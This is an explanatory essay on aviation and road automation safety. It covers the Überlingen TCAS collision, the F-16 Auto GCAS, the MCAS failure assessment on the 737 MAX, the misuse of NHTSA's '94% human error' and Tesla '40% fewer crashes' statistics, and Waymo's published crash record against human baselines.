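On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

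Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Two were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens on two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus. The last events, in seconds before the collision, were these:

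1. At 50 seconds, TCAS called "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits.
2. At 43 seconds, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
3. At 36 seconds, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS within about two seconds.
4. At 33 seconds, a copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.
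5. At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then placed the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left.
6. At 22 seconds, TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain did so.
7. At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew radioed that they were making a TCAS descent. The controller did not hear them.
8. At 8 seconds, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again said that it was calling for a climb.

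The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died. The copilot who had questioned the descent had no official duties on that flight. The Boeing's captain, whose copilot had gone to the lavatory, responded correctly while alone at the controls.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS orders. The altitudes suggest that they would also have missed each other without TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller's instruction came too late to meet the required separation, but without TCAS it would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

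TCAS also had a flaw. The version on both aircraft could reverse its orders during an encounter only after the aircraft had swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet. These two descended almost together, so no reversal came. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, a correction that already existed would have reversed the orders in time for the Boeing to escape. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the flaw as a factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident at Yaizu, Japan. Engineers estimated that this flaw and a second one, in which pilots misread an order to adjust their vertical speed, together created a risk of about one collision every three years in European airspace.

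### Giving the machine priority

At the time, the rules were unclear about which order pilots should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict, but a technical annex warned them never to manoeuvre against an advisory. Under training objectives that ICAO circulated in 1997, reproduced in ICAO (2002), pilots were to follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a controller. The Tupolev's manual put the controller first but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. Only the Boeing's crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

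The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes, along with the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision and the staffing in Zurich. Law (2002), who ran EUROCONTROL's collision-avoidance programme, was already preparing a bulletin on similar incidents when the aircraft collided. In one of them, a controller's instruction had contradicted a TCAS order.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever a controller says. It reasoned that pilots have no better information in the seconds after a command. Neither crew could have relied on sight on a dark night with the aircraft closing at more than 700 knots. ICAO adopted such a rule, which EUROCONTROL (2007) quotes in a bulletin to pilots. The UK CAA's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception if obeying would endanger the aircraft. TCAS therefore takes precedence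 over the controller, but the pilot still makes the final decision.

### How much TCAS reduces the risk

Mid-air collisions are too rare to measure the benefit of TCAS by counting them before and after its introduction, so estimates come largely from models. *Airborne collision avoidance system* puts the reduction in collision risk in Europe at a factor of about 5. In simulations of 500,000 encounters based on US air traffic, the current version cut the risk of a near-collision to about 1.6 percent of its original level when both crews followed its orders.

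The benefit shrinks quickly when crews don't comply. If crews ignore TCAS in one encounter in ten, and this leaves the original risk unchanged in those encounters, the remaining risk is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11 percent of the original, seven times as high as with full compliance. The true effect could be worse, because a crew that flies against a TCAS order, as at Überlingen, can turn a safe pass into a collision.

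Crews have continued to disobey TCAS despite the new rule. In 2015 EUROCONTROL analysed 90 cases in which aircraft over Europe had come too close. Seven were in the most serious category, and in two of those a crew had not followed TCAS and only luck prevented a collision. Learmount described another case for *FlightGlobal*, in which a Boeing 767 crew climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had ordered a descent. The 767 passed an Airbus A319 with a separation of 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

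EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers a newer Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre instead of the pilot. It also covers ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS that is now approved in Europe. In the simulations behind ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, ACAS Xa reduced the probability of near-collisions further.

None of these estimates supports removing air traffic controllers. TCAS acts only after normal separation has failed, and the estimates assume that controllers have already prevented most conflicts. ICAO rules also bar countries from considering TCAS when deciding whether an area needs air traffic control.

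### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can steer the aircraft away from the ground without pilot input. Its software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to meet the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the system works even if the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and a conscious pilot can override it.

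Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil those manoeuvres and give pilots a reason to switch it off. To limit unneeded recoveries, known as nuisance activations, designers make the software wait until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. By the time it acts, the pilot has usually lost consciousness or lost track of the ground, which also makes the system's record easier to interpret.

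Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student pilot who blacked out in a dive. The automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the aircraft fully recovered just under 30 seconds after the loss of control. An F-16 in such a dive can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, and a pilot can stay unconscious for much longer than that.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says it followed nearly three decades of research. By 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians still maintaining it in March 2026. In development tests reported by Air Combat Command, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries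 on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate under test conditions below about 0.18 percent, or one in 560, with 95 percent confidence.

AFRL also states that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. But the 98 percent figure is the developer's own estimate, and the Air Force decides which recoveries count as saves. The published tally omits flight hours and unnecessary activations, so it cannot be turned into a rate. Even so, the evidence for this narrow use is strong, because without the system, often nobody would have been flying the aircraft.

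### MCAS and the pilots Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane met the oncoming air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had judged the danger of an MCAS malfunction.

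MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a false high reading from either one was enough to set off MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

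Boeing rated an unintended activation "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. For this rating, Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a memorised procedure, all without needing exceptional skill or strength. The guidance did not define "immediate" in seconds.

Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other warnings that a bad reading sets off, including a shaking control column, which warns of a possible stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

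On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The control column shook, and after the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew countered it. MCAS later activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

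On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down twice, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The nose was still trimmed downward, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The flight data are consistent with the motor having been reconnected about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then activated again, the aircraft dived, and all 157 people on board died.

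The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for all those warnings, and to require the same of other manufacturers that had relied on immediate pilot action. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were unsatisfactory, and the NTSB was still asking for better ones in 2019.

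People who argue for automation usually say that humans perform badly. Boeing's assessment made the opposite mistake by overestimating how reliable the pilots would be as a safeguard. If it had assumed slower or less accurate responses, it might have rated the hazard as more severe, which would have required stronger protection against a faulty sensor.

### Would better pilots have coped?

Boeing repeatedly said pilots should have been able to handle the malfunction easily, as Kitroeff (2019) reported in *The New York Times*. The aviation writer William Langewiesche blamed a decline in basic flying skill, in an article discussed by Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* (2019). The best evidence for this view is the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely.

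The pilots on that flight survived the malfunction, but this does not show that Boeing's assumption was sound. They had to counter several activations before the captain cut off the motor, and when he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Pilot skill may well have made a difference in the two crashes, but a safety assessment has to describe the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft, in the conditions the failure creates. Two crashes in three known encounters with the failure is too small a sample to estimate how often crews would fail, but it is enough to reject the claim that they would reliably recover.

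### What separates the three systems

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Order a climb or descent | Pull up from the ground | Push the nose down, repeatedly if the reading stayed high |
| Time available | About 35 seconds | A few seconds | Minutes, on both fatal flights |
| Information used | Replies from the other aircraft, independent of ground radar | Aircraft's position and a stored terrain map | Either of two sensors, with no cross-check |
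| Crew response | Practised in simulators by some crews | None needed | Assumed, and tested without the other warnings |
| What pilots were told | Trained on it, but with conflicting rules before 2003 | Know about it and can override it | No specific training |

All three systems had narrow tasks, so a narrow task alone does not make a system safe. The shortage of time matters more, because when only seconds remain, a person may be unable to gather better information or even to act, which is a good reason to let a machine act first. On the MAX flights, the crews had several minutes and the correct sensor reading was available on the other side of the cockpit, but MCAS kept acting on the wrong one.

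Independent information is useful only if the system compares it with its other data or draws on a source that the first failure has not affected. TCAS could detect the danger at Überlingen because it did not depend on Zurich's radar or its controller. MCAS had a second sensor but did not use it as a check. TCAS also has a weakness, since it relies on the altitude each aircraft reports.

Crews also need to know what a system will do and which order to follow when two conflict. The Tupolev's pilots knew about TCAS but had contradictory instructions on whether to obey it. According to *Flying*, Boeing left specific MCAS training out for the MAX because it expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a familiar stabiliser fault. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". Nine days after the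 Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change in which it described the symptoms and instructed crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew faced the same malfunction, and MCAS could still act on a single sensor.

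## Two official figures for automated driving: 94% human error and 40% fewer crashes

Supporters of automated driving have long relied on two statistics from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The first is that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, but this misstates what NHTSA's researchers measured. The second, from 2017, is that crashes in Tesla cars fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, software that keeps a car in its lane. Outside analysts obtained the data behind this figure and found that more than half the cars had incomplete mileage records.

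### How researchers coded a crash

In 2005 Congress authorized NHTSA to study what happens just before crashes, so that engineers could design better warning and braking systems. The last on-scene study was nearly 30 years old and covered one small part of the country. NHTSA's researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before anyone cleared it. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and collected at least 600 kinds of information.

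NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the report to Congress, covers 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. To qualify, a crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, bring an ambulance crew to the scene, and leave at least one car or light truck needing a tow. Statisticians weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. Fewer than 1 percent of the drivers died, so most of the crashes were nonfatal.

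The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events. They first identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. They then chose a critical reason, the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle, or the road and weather. They recorded anything else that might have raised the risk in a separate list of associated factors.

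Two crashes in the rain show how that choice affected the 94 percent figure. In one, the driver of a pickup truck lost control while trying to pass a minivan. The truck's rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers chose a driver error, going too fast for the conditions, as the critical reason and listed the tyres as an associated factor. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes the other crash, in which a Toyota Camry travelling near the speed limit slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread. This time the researchers chose the tyres as the critical reason and listed speed as an associated factor. Both crashes involved worn tyres, rain and too much speed, but only the first counts towards the 94 percent. NHTSA acknowledged that the choice could be subjective.

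The 94 percent figure for human error comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page brief by the statistician Santokh Singh. The figure has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The researchers attributed about 2 percent of critical reasons to vehicles and about 2 percent to the environment, and could not determine the rest.

| Critical reason assigned to the driver | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Share of all crashes |
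|---|---|---|
| Recognition error (distraction, failing to look) | 41% | 39% |
| Decision error (too fast, illegal manoeuvre, misjudged gap) | 33% | 31% |
| Performance error (overcorrecting, poor steering) | 11% | 10% |
| Non-performance (asleep, heart attack) | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 8% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the brief's estimated crash counts. The 2008 report, which used data still going through quality control, put decision errors at 34 percent and performance errors at 10 percent.

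Vehicles received so few critical reasons partly because the researchers did not inspect them in detail. They mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as bad tyres. NHTSA also reported associated factors. It listed at least one road-related factor, usually a wet or slick surface, for 16 percent of vehicles and at least one adverse vehicle condition for 7 percent.

NHTSA told Congress that the critical reason "should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and repeated the point several times. Singh's brief included the same warning. The agency kept the figures when it reissued the brief as *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018) and added a section on the survey's limitations.

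### From critical reason to "human error"

NHTSA did not follow its own advice. The agency wrote on a web page about the safety potential of automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Elaine Chao, Transportation Secretary from 2017 to 2021, also cited the figure. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, later said that automated-vehicle companies had taken it from NHTSA's page and argued that their cars would fix the problem.

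People also cited the figure in debates unrelated to automation. A Maine resident attached the 2015 brief to testimony disputing the value of vehicle safety inspections, and wrote that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent. Another attached the 2018 version, which included extra warnings, and put the drivers' share at 96 percent. Neither mentioned that the researchers had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

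In 2020 the Vision Zero Network, a road-safety campaign group, began urging agencies to drop the 94% figure. Its director, Leah Shahum, said in Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the myth kept communities from adopting effective policies and road designs. Safety groups wrote to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg in December 2021. On 18 January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that the Transportation Department should stop using the figure (Transport Topics, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*).

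NHTSA removed the 94% figure within days. In Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy said that drivers are responsible for their decisions, but that citing the number excuses planners, engineers and regulators and encourages people to think nothing can be done. On 27 January the NTSB (2022) welcomed a new Transportation Department strategy built on the Safe System approach, which covers roads, vehicles and oversight as well as road users.

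Homendy did not offer a better percentage, and there may not be one. Either better tyres or a lower speed might have prevented the pickup crash. When either of two changes would have prevented a crash, the crash can be attributed to both factors, so the shares for drivers, vehicles and roads can add up to more than 100 percent. The survey's shares add up to exactly 100 because it assigned only one critical reason to each crash. That worked for sorting crashes for engineers, but it means the figure can't be used to work out how many crashes would remain without human drivers.

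### How many crashes would automation prevent?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tried to answer that question with the same survey. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how Alexandra Mueller and her colleagues read more than 5,000 case files and sorted the driver-related factors into five types:

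- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or spotting a hazard too late;
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or what another driver would do;
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely;
- execution and performance, such as the wrong evasive manoeuvre;
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

Unlike the original coding, this one allowed a crash to have several types of factor. The team then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. It assumed that these vehicles would see better than people and never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same decisions about risk. They would therefore prevent every crash that involved an incapacitated driver (10 percent of the total) and every crash caused only by sensing errors (23 percent). A crash whose driver was both distracted and speeding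 did not count as prevented, because a car that saw the hazard might still be going too fast to avoid it.

Planning and deciding factors played a part in most of the remaining crashes, which were about two thirds of the total. Mueller put the share involving these factors at 41 percent of all the crashes studied, with speeding a factor in 23 percent and illegal manoeuvres in 15 percent. IIHS concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive quickly.

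Developers objected to the assumption that their cars would speed. PAVE (2020), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities, pointed out that engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributed 38 percent of crashes to those behaviours and added them to the 34 percent that early accounts of the study had given as preventable, for a total of 72 percent. PAVE also mocked IIHS's statement that automated cars would prevent few crashes unless they responded safely to what they saw. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes PAVE as writing that this was like saying "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that even a one-third cut in deaths would be something to be proud of, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms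 Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). General Motors had been calling self-driving cars a key part of reaching "zero crashes".

PAVE's objection is valid but limited. The one-third estimate applies only to cars that take risks as people do, and headline writers left out that condition, much as NHTSA had left out its warning about critical reasons. But PAVE's 72 percent figure also holds only if cars that obey the law make no new mistakes. Both estimates subtract crashes that people cause without adding any that machines cause.

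Machines do make the kinds of mistakes on IIHS's list. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its software at first had difficulty identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path, and then did not carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. PAVE called the crash an outlier. It may be one, but only a count of crashes and miles can show how common such failures are. IIHS has since done such a count for one company, Waymo, and in July 2026 reported 68 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers.

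### The 40 percent reduction

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was on Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Autopilot requires the driver's full attention, so it is a case of the driver supervising the system rather than being displaced by it. NHTSA's reconstruction suggested that the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver did nothing to avoid the crash.

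NHTSA opened an investigation and asked Tesla for data in a July letter (NHTSA, 2016). The agency closed the case on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), NHTSA wrote that the crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". A chart showed 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 after, as Electrek reported. The comparison counted only crashes that set off an airbag.

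Fortune (2017) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted the finding that day. A Bloomberg headline read "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". Insurance Journal (2019) later described the number as an apparent validation of Autopilot by the government's safety regulator.

Even if its arithmetic was right, the closing report could not show that driving on Autopilot was safer than driving by hand, let alone that the software could operate without a driver. According to a footnote, the crash rates covered all miles before and after the software was installed, whether or not the driver had Autopilot switched on. The calculation therefore compared cars with and without the software installed.

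NHTSA also did not publish its counts of crashes or miles. In February 2017 Quality Control Systems, a small Maryland statistics firm, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act. It received no substantive response and sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency's position, the government handed over the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm, which said it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, published its reanalysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

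### The missing miles

NHTSA had added up airbag crashes and miles for 43,781 cars. Before Autosteer there were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million. Afterwards there were 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, which is 39 percent lower.

To divide the miles correctly between the periods before and after installation, NHTSA needed each car's odometer reading at the moment of installation. It asked Tesla for that reading, but the data instead contained the last reading before installation and the next one after, which gave the exact mileage at installation only if they matched. When they differed, some of the miles between them were driven before installation and some after, but NHTSA counted them in neither period. Many cars had only one of the readings, or none.

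| Mileage record | Cars | Before: crashes / million miles driven | After: crashes / million miles driven | Crashes per million miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact at installation | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 | 64 / 52.8 | 0.76 → 1.21 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 | 45 / 63.2 | 1.59 → 0.71 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | 46 / 78.4 | none → 0.59 |
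| No reading around installation | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | 32 / 41.5 | none → 0.77 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 / 64.8 | 192 / 235.9 | 1.33 → 0.81 |

The third and fourth rows contain the clearest error. NHTSA counted 18 crashes that happened before Autosteer was installed, in cars to which it had assigned no miles for that period. This raised the crash rate before Autosteer by adding crashes without adding any miles.

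Missing mileage records can make a crash rate appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles before an update and 20 million after it, with 20 crashes in each period. The rate is 1.0 per million miles in both periods, so the update made no difference. If the records include all the crashes but omit 8 million of the earlier miles, the earlier rate becomes 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67, while the later rate is still 1.0. The update then appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent. Even if there had been 24 crashes after the update, the records would still show a 28 percent drop.

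The measured ratio of the crash rate after Autosteer to the rate before it equals the true ratio multiplied by the share of earlier miles on record and divided by the share of later miles on record. NHTSA's data lacked miles from both periods, but Quality Control Systems found that the gaps fell mostly among cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer. Of the 28,904 cars that had been driven before Autosteer was installed, NHTSA had counted those earlier miles for only about half.

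The 8,881 cars with incomplete records, in the second row of the table, drove about 59 million uncounted miles, 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before installation. If they drove all of those miles before Autosteer was installed, the earlier crash rate was about 0.44, and the rate rose by around 60 percent after installation. If they drove all of them after, the rate fell by about three quarters. The actual change is somewhere between these two figures, but the records are too incomplete to determine it.

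### Did Autosteer increase crashes?

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete mileage, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent. That is the opposite of NHTSA's finding, but it is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The rates are based on just 32 and 64 crashes, so random variation alone makes the 95 percent range for the increase roughly 4 to 143 percent.

Quality Control Systems did not claim to have measured Autosteer's true effect. In its statistical model, which accounted for mileage, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times higher after installation. But in the same model, cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, the reverse of what would be expected. The firm thought this might be a sign of faulty data. Another possible explanation is that a crash takes a car off the road, so cars that crash cover fewer miles. The sample also omits cars scrapped before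 they could receive Autosteer, which would make the period before installation look safer than it was.

Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so only some of the earlier miles included those features. This complicates NHTSA's comparison. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot, but it had asked Tesla only about cars equipped with it. Insurance records offer a partial check. The Highway Loss Data Institute found in 2018 that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13 percent fewer collision claims, but with no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

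By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own calculation "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest". By then people had been citing the 40 percent figure for two years.

### Claims of these kinds in 2025 and 2026

From 2018 to at least 2025, Tesla published its own safety reports comparing the miles its cars travel per crash on Autopilot with the average for all US vehicles. These comparisons avoid one weakness of NHTSA's figure because they count miles driven with the system on, but their baseline has a different problem. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and other limited-access roads, though NHTSA noted the software did not stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The national average includes city streets, where junctions and pedestrians make crashes more frequent.

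The effect can be large. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 on other roads, and drive the same number of miles on each, for an average of 2. A system that has no effect on safety but is used only on highways will have a rate of 1 and look 50 percent safer than the average driver. Teslas are also newer than the average US car, and have safety features that work with Autopilot off. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of road and similar cars, and Tesla controls the data needed to make it. Even then, the result would measure a driver and a machine together. NHTSA recorded in a later investigation that Tesla itself describes Autopilot as working under the driver's direct supervision.

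The claim about human error also remains in use, and Bhargava and Berkey relied on a version of it in 2024. Some advocates now make a better-supported argument from measured crash rates. In a statement published by the Governors Highway Safety Association in July 2026, its head, Jonathan Adkins, responded to the IIHS study of Waymo by complaining that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year on roads with human drivers. The study did measure a difference, but only for one company's cars in four cities, while the deaths Adkins cited occurred nationwide.

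Mileage is still missing for every other company. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not how far the cars drive. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), the study behind the Waymo figure, calculated crash rates only for Waymo because no other company published the mileage needed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 70 of the 159 automated-vehicle crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police involved Cruise, Zoox and other companies. Nobody outside those companies can say how many miles their cars drove.

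## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has offered driverless rides since 2020. Unlike its competitors, it publishes its mileage, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. No other claim that automated driving is safer than human driving has as much published evidence behind it, and anyone can download the data and reanalyze them.

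### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Directly comparing crash reports would make Waymo look worse than it is. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers do not report roughly half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

Waymo's researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that are hard to overlook: those with a reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a serious injury or death. They estimate how often human drivers have such crashes in four steps:

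1. They take police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
3. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about. They make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
4. They reweight each city's rate towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

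The correction for unreported crashes raises the human injury-crash rate by 47 percent (1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47). Without it, Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower.

Reweighting the human crash rate to match where robotaxis drive can matter as much. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet's own rate is 1, it is 64 percent below the city average and 79 percent below the rate for people driving in the same places. The reweighted comparison is fairer, but it depends on good traffic counts for each neighbourhood. Those counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late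 at night.

### The record so far

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed version of the comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and found significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks in all three categories. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these collisions with injuries (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

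The figures through June 2026 cover nearly five times that distance. Waymo reports them as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, such as "95% fewer" and "55 fewer" for serious injuries. Dividing 55 by the unrounded reduction, 94.82 percent, gives about 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers, so Waymo had 3.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95 percent range |
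|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the table are exact Poisson intervals, the standard method for rare events, and treat the human rate as known. A count of three crashes is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1 to 15 percent of the 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo's advantage in serious crashes is therefore large, but the estimated 95 percent reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

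More than half of the 58 expected crashes come from San Francisco, where Waymo estimates the human crash rate at nearly four times that of Phoenix. An error in that estimate could distort the total. Without San Francisco, there are about 25 expected crashes and one observed, still a reduction of about 96 percent.

The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in Waymo's June 2026 update and 95 percent now. Those percentages are consistent with a constant total of three serious crashes over a growing number of miles. The total could still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then. Reclassifying three crashes as serious would lower the reduction to about 90 percent.

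The improvement also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes and had 88, a reduction of only 48 percent. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the other vehicle hits the Waymo.

### Why deaths are still hard to compare

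Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. In their IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

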